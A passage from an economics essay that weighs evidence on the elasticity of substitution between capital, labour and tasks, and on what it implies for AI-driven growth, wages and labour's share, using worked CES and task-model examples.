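The two estimates of σ for AI laboratories, −0.10 and 2.58, come from 27 observations. For capital and labour in the rest of the economy, economists have published thousands of estimates, most of them below one. But results in the growth models mostly depend on the elasticity between tasks, which economists have rarely measured directly and usually infer from data on capital and labour.

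### From a single plant to a whole sector

If wages rise by 10 per cent while machines cost the same, a car plant will replace some workers with robots. This is substitution between capital and labour within a plant. The plant's costs also rise by less than those of a rival that employs more people per car, so some buyers switch from the rival's cars to the plant's. This substitution between consumer goods also moves the economy towards capital.

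Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, show how the two responses add up:

$$\sigma_{\text{sector}} = (1-\chi)\,\sigma_{\text{plant}} + \chi\,\varepsilon$$

Here ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage of its sales that a plant loses when it raises its price by 1 per cent. The index χ measures how much capital shares differ between plants, from zero if they are all the same to one if some plants use only machines and the rest use only people. It averages about 0.1 within American manufacturing industries.

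The estimate of the plant elasticity uses a census of more than 180,000 plants and compares plants in the same industry that faced different local wages. Machines cost about the same everywhere in the country, so mainly the price of labour differs. The ratio of capital spending to labour spending was about 5 to 7 per cent lower where wages were 10 per cent higher, which puts the plant elasticity between 0.3 and 0.5. If σ were one, the ratio would be the same in every town.

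Wages might be high in some places because of better local technology, which would distort this comparison. Oberfield and Raval therefore repeated it using only the wage differences due to climate and geography, which affect wages because people accept lower pay to live somewhere pleasant. The results hardly changed.

They inferred the demand elasticity from profit margins, because a plant whose customers leave easily can't charge much more than its costs. A price 25 per cent above cost implies an elasticity of 5. In 1987 the values ranged from 3 to 7 across industries. Plants also spend heavily on materials, which weakens the link between wages and prices, and this reduces the number that belongs in the formula to 2.9 on average. With a plant elasticity of 0.43, a typical industry has

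$$0.9 \times 0.43 + 0.1 \times 2.9 \approx 0.68$$

Buyers switch between the products of different industries much less readily, with an elasticity of about one. Including this switching raises the figure to 0.72 for all manufacturing in 1987. By 2007 it had fallen to 0.54.

Comparing towns leaves out how inventors might respond to a nationwide wage rise. They might develop better labour-saving machines, which plants everywhere could then buy. When Oberfield and Raval add this response to their model, the long-run elasticity lies between their estimate and one, so a long-run value of 0.9 would be compatible with their data.

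### Why the elasticity between tasks is lower

Jones and Tonetti treat the elasticity between capital and labour as an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks. In the basic task model, the ratio of capital to labour is proportional to β/(1−β), where β is the automated share. When relative wages rise by 1 per cent, the ratio rises by σ per cent if β stays put, and by more if firms also automate more tasks. The elasticity that economists measure is

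$$\sigma_{KL} = \sigma + \frac{1}{\beta(1-\beta)}\cdot\frac{d\beta}{d\ln(w/r)}$$

where w is the wage and r is the rental price of capital. The last term can't be negative, since firms don't hand tasks back to people because people have become more expensive.

A small amount of automation makes this term large. Suppose machines do half of all tasks, and a 10 per cent rise in relative wages leads firms to automate another half per cent of all tasks. The term is then 0.2, so a measured elasticity of 0.5 between capital and labour would imply an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. If firms automated another 1 per cent of all tasks instead, the term would be 0.4 and the implied elasticity between tasks would be 0.1.

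Based on this argument, Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is 0.3 in their growth calculations. The assumption is reasonable, but the argument only gives an upper bound on σ. To find how far below the bound σ lies, economists would need to measure how β responds to wages.

### Why the same history fits many values of σ

Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved in 1978 that data on output, inputs and marginal products over time cannot by themselves reveal σ. Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, gives figures that make the difficulty easy to see. Between 1987 and 2021, capital per worker in American private industry grew by 1.7 per cent a year, and wages grew by 0.9 per cent a year relative to the rental price of capital. If firms minimise costs, the two growth rates satisfy

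$$g_{K/L} = \sigma\, g_{w/r} + (1-\sigma)\, b$$

where b is the bias of technical change, the rate at which technology makes labour more effective relative to capital. Any value of σ except one fits the data exactly with the right b.

| σ | Bias needed to fit the data (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 8.9 |
| 1.25 | −2.3 |
| 1.9 | 0 |

An economist who assumes that technical change is unbiased will conclude that capital and labour are strong gross substitutes, while one who believes that it mainly makes workers more productive will conclude that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is about ½.

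The low values also imply that capital has become less effective. At σ = ½, its effectiveness fell by 0.9 per cent a year, which seems odd for a period that includes the internet. Young calculates that σ would have to exceed 1.38 for both capital and labour to have become more effective, or 1.72 using only the years since 2004.

This is not a good argument for a high σ, because firms have not kept using machines for the same tasks. When σ is below one, automation spreads capital over more tasks and makes it look less effective, as in the accounting by Jones and Tonetti. Young favours this explanation. The alternative is that official statistics have missed a lot of productivity growth, but at σ = ½ this would require TFP to have grown nearly four times as fast since 2004 as they show.

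Young's own estimate of σ is about ½. It relies on an assumption Young calls "heroic", that shocks to the productivity of capital, labour and purchased inputs are unrelated to each other. Young reaches similar conclusions about productivity in several checks that relax this assumption, but these checks take the estimated elasticities as given, so they can't confirm the ½.

### Publication bias

*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collects 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from 121 studies. The average is 0.9 if each study gets equal weight, which is close enough to one that Cobb-Douglas looks like a reasonable approximation. About a fifth of the estimates are above one.

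They argue that this average is too high because researchers throw away some of their results. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.5. A study with noisy data is as likely to estimate −0.5 as 1.5. A researcher who gets −0.5 knows something has gone wrong and tries another method, but one who gets 1.5 may find it plausible and publish it.

If this happens often, noisy published estimates should be higher on average than precise ones, and they are. When the standard error is 0.1 larger, the estimate is typically about 0.09 higher. Extending this linear trend to a standard error of zero gives an elasticity of about 0.5. Four other correction methods, which don't assume a straight line, give between 0.43 and 0.55.

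Gechert and colleagues get from 0.5 to their preferred value of 0.3 by making two judgements about method. They prefer comparisons between industries to comparisons between countries, and they prefer studies that use firms' response to the price of capital, because studies that use only wages tend to give higher estimates. The 95 per cent interval around 0.3 extends up to 0.6. Jones and Tonetti cite the paper for 0.3, while Young cites it for 0.5.

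Industry-level elasticities leave out switching between industries, so preferring them lowers the answer, but only slightly in Oberfield and Raval's figures, where that switching raised the elasticity from 0.68 to 0.72. The choice between 0.3 and 0.5 is harder to settle, because several methods confirm the correction for publication bias, but the further reduction depends on which studies one trusts. Another survey, by Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, covers only American data and, according to Young, puts plausible values between 0.45 and 0.87.

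### Estimates above one

Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated an elasticity of 1.25 in 2014 by comparing how the price of capital goods had changed in different countries. Thomas Piketty's estimates, from the same year, are between 1.3 and 1.6. Both used an elasticity above one to explain why labour's share of income had fallen, since cheaper or more abundant capital reduces that share only if capital and labour are gross substitutes.

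Comparing countries is difficult because they differ in much besides the price of machines. If the countries where machines became cheap also automated or moved work abroad faster for other reasons, labour's share would have fallen there whatever σ was, and the estimate of σ would be too high. Gechert and colleagues find that cross-country estimates tend to be high, and cite work by Glover and Short on biases in the Karabarbounis and Neiman estimate. Oberfield and Raval's comparison of towns avoids much of this problem because the plants are all in one country and can buy the same technology.

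I find the evidence for an elasticity of substitution below one over the past few decades convincing. It comes from studies of plants, industries and whole economies, which use methods with different weaknesses. The evidence is much less clear on whether the elasticity is 0.3 or 0.7.

### The income share of computers

Jones and Tonetti also find simpler evidence in the share of American private business income that goes to owners of computers. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though computing power has grown enormously. They point out that a production function with σ below one predicts this.

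Falling prices alone would have left the share unchanged if σ were one and raised it if σ were above one. The direction of the change therefore supports Jones and Tonetti's choice of a σ below one, but its size is hard to reconcile with their value of 0.3. In a CES function, if the relative price of computing falls by a factor of P, the ratio of computing costs to all other costs falls by a factor of P^(1−σ). The table applies this formula to a starting share of 4.3 per cent.

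| Fall in the price of computing | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.9% | 1.4% | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| 100-fold | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 4.3% |

The actual share of 3.0 per cent corresponds to a σ of 0.84 if the price fell tenfold and 0.92 if it fell a hundredfold. A tenfold fall is modest for this technology, because at the 48 per cent annual decline that Thompson and colleagues report for microprocessors up to 2004, prices would have fallen fourteenfold in the first four years.

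A σ of 0.3 can still fit the data if computers took over more tasks as their price fell. They would need to do about 3.4 times as many tasks as in 2000 if the price fell tenfold, and about 17 times as many if it fell a hundredfold. The 3.4-fold increase seems quite possible, given how far computers have spread. But then the income share reflects two large effects that nearly cancel, and we can't use it to measure either one.

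The fall also looks larger because it is measured from a peak of 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom. Measured from the earlier 3.7 per cent, it is only about half as large.

Jones and Tonetti's figures come from a statistical release of December 2024, so they exclude the AI data centres built since then. That investment could well have raised the share again, but a higher share wouldn't by itself mean that σ is above one, because AI is also giving computers new tasks to do. A better test would be to track spending on tasks that computers already did.

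### From writing code to releasing software

Software development gives more direct evidence on substitution between tasks, because AI has changed some stages of the work much more than others. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers active a year earlier.

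The table shows the increase in weekly output about half a year after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. The last column adds the effects of agents, which are newer tools that write and edit code themselves. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes before they become part of the program.

| Stage | Autocomplete | All AI tools |
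|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 30% |

According to Demirer and colleagues, the decline occurs because people still have to review, combine and release the code. They use the whole pattern to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next.

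The drop from a 180 per cent increase in commits to a 30 per cent increase in releases is not enough to show that σ is below one. Even in a Cobb-Douglas function, extra code would raise releases less than proportionally if other inputs stayed the same. If code had an exponent of one quarter, 2.8 times as many commits would produce about 1.3 times as many releases, which matches the increase in the table.

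In Demirer and colleagues' model, if σ is one and code matters equally at every stage, each stage passes on the same fraction of the gain from AI, measured in logarithms. If σ is below one, the first stage absorbs most of the gain. Autocomplete is the cleanest test because it helps only with writing lines. About 35 per cent of its gain survives the first step, from lines to files, and an average of 70 per cent survives each later step. This fits a low σ. But the first step relies on counting lines, and AI tends to write wordier code, so some of the lost gain may never have been useful output.

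The estimate of 0.25 also assumes that human effort at the later stages stayed fixed. If developers moved time from writing code to reviewing it, σ would have to be even lower to explain such a small rise in releases. On the other hand, the effect on releases was still growing during the study's 30 weeks, and a count of releases doesn't measure how much each one improves the software. The release figure also leaves out agents that work unsupervised, because they can't publish releases. Leaving them out of the commit figure too would lower the increase in commits to about 145 per cent, so this doesn't explain much of the gap.

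App stores received more new apps, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. This is weak evidence about σ in production, because the new apps may be poor, people may take time to find them, or people with limited time may use them in place of other apps. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether quality or discovery is responsible.

The study is good evidence that extra code is worth little without the work that turns it into a product, but it can't show how long people will be needed for that work. If AI learns to review code and manage releases, the bottleneck could disappear even though σ between the stages remains 0.25.

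### Beyond the range of past data

Capital per worker rose by less than 80 per cent in Young's data over 34 years. Over that range, two economies that started with the same capital share, one with σ = ½ and the other with σ = 1, would differ in output by only about 4 per cent, so economists rely on prices and income shares to estimate σ. Many AI forecasts involve a hundred or a thousand times as much capital per worker. Estimates from past data apply to these forecasts only if σ is constant, and in some production functions σ can vary.

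A sector's elasticity can change even if plants' technology and customers' tastes stay the same. Suppose firms that run entirely on machines account for half of an industry's spending on capital and labour, and ordinary firms with a capital share of 30 per cent account for the rest. In Oberfield and Raval's formula χ is then 0.54, compared with about 0.1 in their data. With an elasticity of 0.4 inside the ordinary firms and the same 2.9 for demand, the industry's elasticity is about 1.8. Capital and labour have become gross substitutes because customers can switch from firms that employ people to firms that run on machines. No manufacturing industry in the 1987 data had a χ above 0.2, so past estimates couldn't have detected this.

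Some evidence suggests that the elasticity varies with circumstances. In the 2014 draft of their paper, Oberfield and Raval found substantially higher values in less-developed countries than in the United States.

Oberfield and Raval's estimates end in 2007, so newer plant data could show whether χ is rising as firms adopt AI. If almost fully automated firms take customers from less automated ones, the low estimates from manufacturing will become a poor guide, and even a σ of 0.3 inside each firm would limit the sector's growth less.

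To test substitution between tasks, a software company could randomly give some teams more AI and others more human reviewers. If extra reviewers greatly increased the number of releases and extra AI barely did, that would support a σ near 0.25 without relying on counts of lines of code.

Companies' AI bills could give evidence on a larger scale if they separate spending on tasks that AI already did from spending on tasks it has just taken over. When the price of AI halves, spending on the old tasks relative to other costs should fall by 38 per cent if σ is 0.3, fall by 7 per cent if σ is 0.9, and double if σ is 2.

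## Whether the elasticity stays constant when machines become abundant

In Cobb-Douglas functions, CES functions and the basic task model, the elasticity between tasks (σ) stays the same however abundant machines become. Economic theory doesn't require a constant σ, but economists assume one because it is simple and fits the modest changes in past data well.

Assuming that σ is constant hardly affects the gains from small improvements, and Restrepo's linear economy doesn't need the assumption. But two other results depend on σ at quantities of machines that no economy has ever had: the ceiling on output when σ is below one and people keep some tasks, and lasting growth from capital alone when σ is above one.

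### Tasks that are useful but not essential

In their reply to Restrepo, Thompson and colleagues describe a production function in which tasks are imperfect substitutes but none is essential. It is a Kimball aggregator, which defines output Y indirectly:

$$\sum_i G\!\left(\frac{X_i}{Y}\right) = 1$$

X_i is the amount of task i. The function G rises from G(0) = 0 to G(1) = 1, less and less steeply, and its slope at zero is a finite number b. The marginal product of task i is

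$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_i} = \frac{G'(X_i/Y)}{\sum_j G'(X_j/Y)\,(X_j/Y)}$$

Suppose machines do more and more of one task while all the others stay fixed. For the growing task, X/Y approaches one, so output grows in proportion to that task alone. For every other task, X/Y approaches zero, and its marginal product levels off at b/G′(1). In a CES function the corresponding slope at zero is infinite, so a task that stays scarce becomes more and more valuable.

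A function like this can't have a constant σ. When the price of a task rises by 1 per cent, firms cut its amount relative to output, x = X_i/Y, by −G′(x)/(xG″(x)) per cent. If that percentage stayed below some fixed number as x fell to zero, the slope of G would become infinite. So if the slope is finite, a task becomes easier to replace as it gets scarcer.

A simpler function with the same properties makes a numerical example possible. Let M be the amount of work that machines do, and L the amount that people do:

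$$Y = 0.05\,(M+L) + 0.9\cdot\frac{2ML}{M+L}$$

The first part lets machines or people produce a little on their own, and the second is a CES function with σ = ½. The table holds L at one and compares this economy with an ordinary CES economy that starts with the same σ and income shares.

| Machine work | σ at that point | Output | Output if σ stayed at 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
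| 2 | 0.59 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 38 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | about 500 | 52 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | no limit | no limit | 2.4 |

When machine work has doubled, the two outputs differ by only 0.1 per cent, and labour's share is 63.0 per cent in one economy and 63.5 in the other. Capital per worker didn't double in Young's data, so we couldn't distinguish the two economies using data like his. Yet only one has a ceiling, at 2.4. A low σ today therefore doesn't prove a permanent ceiling.

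Growth can stop even without a ceiling. In the example, an extra unit of machine work eventually adds only 0.05 to output. If a unit of output makes one machine, people save 30 per cent of output and 5 per cent of machines wear out each year, accumulation stops at about 15 machines, with output at 2.5. Growth continues past that point only if machines get cheaper or better. Palivos and Karagiannis (2010), in *The Elasticity of Substitution as an Engine of Growth*, show that a σ above one in the limit is sufficient, but not necessary, for unbounded growth to be possible. Even then, capital's marginal product must stay high enough to cover depreciation.

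Inventions can also raise σ. Baumol's standard example of work that nobody can speed up was performing a string quartet, but he acknowledged in 1967 that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance. An estimate of σ from before the gramophone could not have reflected those substitutes.

### Automating remote work

In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett considered AI that can do everything people can do from home on a computer, but no physical work. He used the language model GPT-4o to classify the tasks in American occupations, and it rated 34 per cent of them as remote. He then put remote and on-site work into a CES function, increased remote work 100- to 1,000-fold, and assumed that half of the displaced remote workers would move to on-site tasks.

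In this calculation, GDP doubles if σ between remote and on-site work is 0.5. It grows more than tenfold if σ is 10, which Barnett thought more likely. With σ at 10, the formula gives roughly 30-fold growth for a hundredfold increase in remote work and 300-fold for a thousandfold increase.

The main evidence for a high σ comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to remote work, yet GDP fell by only 9.2 per cent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, partly because millions of people stopped working. Fitting the function to data since 2008 gave a σ of 12.9, but Barnett warned readers not to take this figure seriously. Barnett also cited a survey of 682 estimates of the elasticity between skilled and unskilled labour. Most are between 1 and 3, and correcting for publication bias raises the likely value to about 4.

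The pandemic is weak evidence about how well one task can replace another. An accountant who works at the kitchen table is doing the same task in a different place. The tasks that moved online were the easiest to move, so we didn't learn how well remote work could replace plumbing or nursing. Government stimulus also supported spending during the same months.

Barnett recognised that the small fall in GDP might only mean that many tasks could always have been done remotely. He argues that this would not change the conclusion, since AI could then take over more of the economy. The gains would still be large, but the most dramatic figures would not hold, because if 60 per cent of work were remote and σ were 0.5, output would grow by a factor of at most 4.4.

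Barnett's pessimistic value of 0.5 may also be too high. It comes from studies of how people choose between food and other goods, whereas Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks. At 0.3, Barnett's calculation gives a gain of about 50 per cent instead of a doubling.

### How a high elasticity can hide a bottleneck

Even if σ between remote and on-site work is about 4 today, it might fall below one as remote work becomes abundant, because an average for the whole economy can hide firms that can't do without on-site work.

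Take an economy with two kinds of firms that start with equal sales. Online firms spend 80 per cent of their costs on remote work and 20 per cent on on-site work, and local firms do the opposite. Inside each firm, σ between the two kinds of work is 0.5. Customers switch easily between online and local firms, with an elasticity of 10. This is a two-level, or nested, CES function. The formula that Oberfield and Raval used for plants gives the overall elasticity:

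$$0.64 \times 0.5 + 0.36 \times 10 \approx 3.9$$

Now let remote work increase while the number of on-site workers stays fixed, though these workers can change firms.

| Remote work | Overall σ at that point | Output | Output if σ stayed at 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 11.4 | 397 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 11.6 | no limit |

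As remote work gets cheaper, online firms cut their prices and take customers from local ones. By the time remote work has increased tenfold, online firms have more than 99.9 per cent of sales, so hardly any customers are left to switch. Almost all the remaining substitution is inside the online firms, where σ is 0.5. The overall elasticity has already fallen below one after a fivefold increase in remote work.

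As in the first example, data from a doubling of machines can't show whether σ will stay constant, because output is 1.48 whether it does or later falls sharply. If σ did fall, an economist who had fitted a CES function to those data would overestimate output 35-fold after a thousandfold increase in machines.

The ceiling depends mainly on how much on-site work the online firms need. If on-site work made up 5 per cent of their costs at the start instead of 20, output could grow about 160-fold. At 1 per cent it could grow about 3,750-fold, and at zero there would be no ceiling. The earlier example had no ceiling because its firms ran entirely on machines, so customers' switching raised the elasticity and kept it high.

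### When a change of form moves a threshold

Economists can also use nested functions to check how far a result depends on one part of a model. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, Yango (2026) combines labour with AI capital in an inner CES layer, then combines that bundle with physical capital in an outer Cobb-Douglas layer. More AI capital raises wages in this model if the inner elasticity is below 1/α, where α is physical capital's share of income. With α at 0.33, the threshold is 3.03. Yango sets the inner elasticity to 2, so more AI capital raises wages.

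As a test, Yango replaces the outer Cobb-Douglas layer with a CES function. When AI makes the labour–AI bundle 1 per cent larger, labour becomes scarcer within the bundle, which raises the wage by 1/σ_in per cent. But the larger bundle has to share the same physical capital, so each unit of it loses s_K/σ_out per cent of its value, where s_K is physical capital's share of income. Wages therefore rise if

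$$\sigma_{\text{in}} < \frac{\sigma_{\text{out}}}{s_K}$$

Without the Cobb-Douglas form, AI still lowers wages once the inner elasticity exceeds a threshold, but that threshold changes with the outer elasticity. It is 2.42 when the outer elasticity is 0.8 and 3.64 when it is 1.2. If the inner elasticity is 2, AI lowers wages when the outer elasticity is below about 0.67.

Yango concludes that the result doesn't depend on the Cobb-Douglas form. But the condition for this may not hold, because many estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are below 0.67. Yango uses such estimates as a guide to the inner elasticity, although they mostly concern ordinary machines and buildings, which belong in the outer layer. If the outer elasticity is 0.5, the threshold falls to 1.5, and AI lowers wages in Yango's baseline.

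The threshold also changes as AI accumulates, even when the elasticities in both layers are constant. If the outer elasticity is 0.8 and the labour–AI bundle grows fourfold while physical capital stays fixed, physical capital's share rises from 33 to 41 per cent and the threshold falls from 2.42 to 1.95. An inner elasticity of 2 lies between these two thresholds, so AI would raise wages at first and later lower them.

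### How a constant elasticity could arise

Firms do not choose machines using a CES formula, so a constant σ for the whole economy needs an explanation. One possibility is that the smooth production function comes from adding up many production methods, each of which uses inputs in fixed proportions.

Hendrik Houthakker worked out the first example in the 1950s. In his model, each firm uses capital and labour in fixed proportions, so σ is zero within it. Firms differ in efficiency, and their only choice is whether to produce or shut down. When wages rise, firms that need a lot of labour close, which shifts the economy towards capital. If efficiency follows a Pareto distribution, where each doubling of efficiency cuts the number of firms that reach it by the same proportion, the economy as a whole has a Cobb-Douglas production function, with σ equal to one.

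Charles Jones's 2005 version lets a firm choose its method. A method with labour productivity a and capital productivity b produces whichever is smaller, aL or bK. Suppose the fraction of methods with labour productivity above a is proportional to a^(−p), the fraction with capital productivity above b is proportional to b^(−q), and the two productivities are independent. The best methods available then lie along a curve on which a^p·b^q is constant. A firm that wastes neither input has aL = bK = Y, so a is Y/L and b is Y/K. Substituting these into the curve gives

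$$\left(\frac{Y}{L}\right)^{p}\left(\frac{Y}{K}\right)^{q} = \text{constant}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Y \propto K^{\frac{q}{p+q}}L^{\frac{p}{p+q}}$$

This is a Cobb-Douglas function, even though no single method allows any substitution. If p is 2 and q is 1, capital's exponent is one third.

Growiec (2008), in *Production functions and distributions of unit factor productivities*, shows that a different distribution gives a different form. Under a Weibull distribution, highly productive methods are much rarer, and each doubling of productivity is harder to find than the last. The curve of best methods becomes a^h + b^h = constant, up to weights, where h is the exponent of the distribution. The same substitution now gives a CES function with

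$$\sigma = \frac{1}{1+h}$$

If h is one, σ is ½. σ thus reflects how quickly good methods run out as firms look for more extreme ones. Firms in an economy with a thousand times as much capital per worker would want methods that get far more out of each worker than any in use today. σ stays constant only if such methods keep becoming rarer in the same regular way far beyond the range anyone has explored. If they follow a Pareto pattern at first and then become much rarer, σ would be about one today and lower later.

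Jones's result also depends on the two productivities being independent. Growiec (2006), in *A New Class of Production Functions*, drops that assumption and derives a broader class of functions that includes Cobb-Douglas and CES as special cases.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) applies Houthakker's approach to AI. In its model, firms divide their work into steps. People do some steps by hand, AI does sequences of others, and a person then checks the result. Each firm needs manual labour, checking labour and capital in fixed proportions. When checking becomes cheaper, no firm changes its own mix, but more firms find AI worth using. If how well firms use AI follows a suitable distribution, the economy as a whole has a CES production function with σ below one.

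The paper doesn't explain why σ would be low, because it assumes σ is below one and its method works for any value in that range. Its more useful finding is that economists can't tell from economy-wide data how firms organise their work. They could know today's σ exactly and still not know which steps require people, or what would happen if AI learned to check its own results.

### Britain's escape from land

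During the Industrial Revolution, the fixed supply of land stopped holding back England's economy. Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson estimated in a 2025 paper that productivity in England did not grow before 1600. Until then, wages rose only when the population fell, leaving more land for each person. Productivity then began to rise, and around 1800 growth accelerated so much that wages increased more in 60 years than in the previous 200.

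Population, wages and capital all grew quickly after 1750, but land rents stayed nearly flat. If the economy had still needed land as much as before, land would have become much scarcer relative to everything else and rents would have soared. Coal is a likely reason they didn't, because steam engines could use it in place of energy from wood and animals, and mining it takes little land. Being near a coalfield helped European cities grow, but only after 1750.

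A 1700 estimate of σ between land and other inputs might have been right about farming and still have given a poor forecast for the economy. Industry used so little land that it could outgrow farming even if land remained hard to replace in growing wheat.

AI could do the same with labour, but only if AI services became most of the economy and their whole supply chain, including chip factories, data-centre construction and power stations, needed very little labour. The labour needed in that supply chain corresponds to the online firms' on-site costs in the nested example, where reducing those costs from 20 per cent to 1 per cent raised the ceiling from about 12-fold to 3,750-fold.

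The comparison with land has weaknesses. Britain imported food and cotton grown on other countries' land, which kept rents down at home even where nothing had replaced land. Labour also has far more uses than farmland did. People can buy more manufactured goods without the economy needing much more farmland. But if people spend more of their income on work that still needs human labour as they get richer, AI services might never make up most of the economy.

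Economists can check the second condition without forecasting what AI will be able to do, by adding up the labour costs at every stage of the AI supply chain each year. The closest existing measure is the Stanford tracker's capital share for electronics, which so far shows no move away from labour.

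## What happens to labour's share and to wages

Production functions that give different growth forecasts also divide income differently between workers and owners of capital. A Cobb-Douglas function keeps labour's share constant. In a CES function, the share rises or falls with capital per worker, depending on σ. In a task model, it also depends on how quickly firms automate. Wages can move differently from the share because

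$$\text{wage} = \text{labour share} \times \text{output per worker}$$

If labour's share falls by 1 per cent while output per worker rises by 3 per cent, the wage rises by about 2 per cent.

### How the share responds to capital

In a Cobb-Douglas economy the wage is (1−α)Y/L, so labour's share is 1−α however much capital there is. Better technology raises wages and capital income in the same proportion. According to *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), this became a problem when labour's share started falling in advanced economies in the 1980s, because a function in which technical progress can't favour capital can't account for the fall. Economists turned to the CES function, in which technical progress can favour capital. In Zeira's task-based version of Cobb-Douglas, α is the fraction of tasks that are automated, so labour's share can change. If machines take over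 another 5 per cent of all tasks, it falls by five percentage points.

In a CES economy, with s_K for capital's share and s_L for labour's, the ratio is

$$\frac{s_K}{s_L} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

Suppose labour's share is 60 per cent and capital per worker doubles. Labour's share rises to 75 per cent if σ is ½, stays at 60 if σ is 1, and falls to 51 if σ is 2.

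Better machines have the same effect as more machines. Trammell and Korinek pointed out in 2023 that if σ is below one and AI only makes capital more productive, labour's share should rise towards 100 per cent. But the share has fallen in recent decades, especially in the industries that automated most. A model with σ below one must therefore include something else, such as automation of new tasks, to explain the fall.

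Making workers more effective has the opposite effect on labour's share, and it can temporarily lower wages. If every worker becomes 1 per cent more effective and capital stays fixed, the wage changes by 1 − s_K/σ per cent. With a capital share (s_K) of 40 per cent and σ of 0.3, the wage falls by a third of a per cent, because effective labour has become more plentiful relative to capital. Wages recover as firms add capital.

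### Automation against capital accumulation

In the task model of Aghion and colleagues, the same ratio also depends on the automated share β:

$$\frac{s_K}{s_L} = \left(\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{-\frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}}$$

Automation lowers labour's share at any σ, while more capital raises it when σ is below one.

The table starts from an economy with σ = ½, one unit of labour and three units of capital, in which machines do half of the tasks. It shows what happens if β rises to 0.7, if capital doubles, and if both happen together.

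| | Output | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 75% | 2.25 |
| β rises to 0.7 | 3.95 | 36% | 1.40 |
| Capital doubles | 3.43 | 86% | 2.94 |
| Both | 5.83 | 52% | 3.05 |

When automation is combined with extra capital, labour's share falls by nearly a third, but the wage rises by 36 per cent because output almost doubles. Automation without extra capital cuts the wage by 38 per cent, because the same number of workers share three fifths as many tasks and output doesn't rise enough to compensate.

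The next table repeats the calculation for other values of σ. The first three columns of results show how much each change multiplies the ratio of capital's share to labour's.

| σ | β rises to 0.7 | Capital doubles | Both | Capital growth that would restore the old share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16.9 | 0.20 | 3.3 | 3.4-fold |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 0.50 | 2.7 | 5.4-fold |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.93 | 2.4 | about 4,800-fold |
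| 1 | 2.3 | 1 | 2.3 | none is enough |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.2 | none is enough |

When both changes happen, labour's share falls at every σ, and the ratio changes by a fairly similar factor. Whether the share could later recover depends much more on σ. If automation paused, capital accumulation could restore the old share within a few decades at σ = 0.3, but at σ = 0.9 it would take so much capital that the fall would in practice be permanent.

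### New tasks and better machines

Labour's share was roughly constant through more than a century of automation. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) argues that people offset the automation by inventing new tasks in which labour has a comparative advantage. It calls this the reinstatement effect, as opposed to automation's displacement effect, and finds that new tasks always raise labour's share.

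The number of new tasks needed depends on whether they replace old ones. Suppose machines do 50 of 100 tasks and then take over 10 more. If each new task replaces one that machines did, 10 new tasks bring the automated share back to half. If all the old tasks remain, it takes 20, because machines now do 60 tasks and people must also do 60.

Under Cobb-Douglas, labour's share stays constant if β does. When σ is below one, labour's share would rise as capital accumulated even with β constant, unless workers also became more effective.

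Using US industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower employment growth over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. The balance between old and new tasks was therefore already shifting against labour before generative AI.

AI might also do the new tasks. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs only recombine basic tasks that people have always done. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what output one wants, writing instructions, reading the result and judging whether to try again. Trammell and Korinek add that people have a finite set of abilities, so machines that had all of them could do any new task too. This is a strong argument about the very long run, but it has little bearing on the next decade or two, when machines may still lack some of those abilities.

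Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu offered another explanation in 2024 that doesn't require new tasks. With σ below one, automation lowers capital's overall effectiveness by spreading it over more tasks, but machines also get better at the tasks they already do, which raises it. If the two effects cancel, growth is steady and shares are constant. Trammell and Korinek describe this as a version of the task model in which capital's overall effectiveness stays constant.

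For the effects to cancel, machines must improve at a rate of

$$\frac{1}{1-\sigma}\cdot\frac{1}{\beta}\frac{d\beta}{dt}$$

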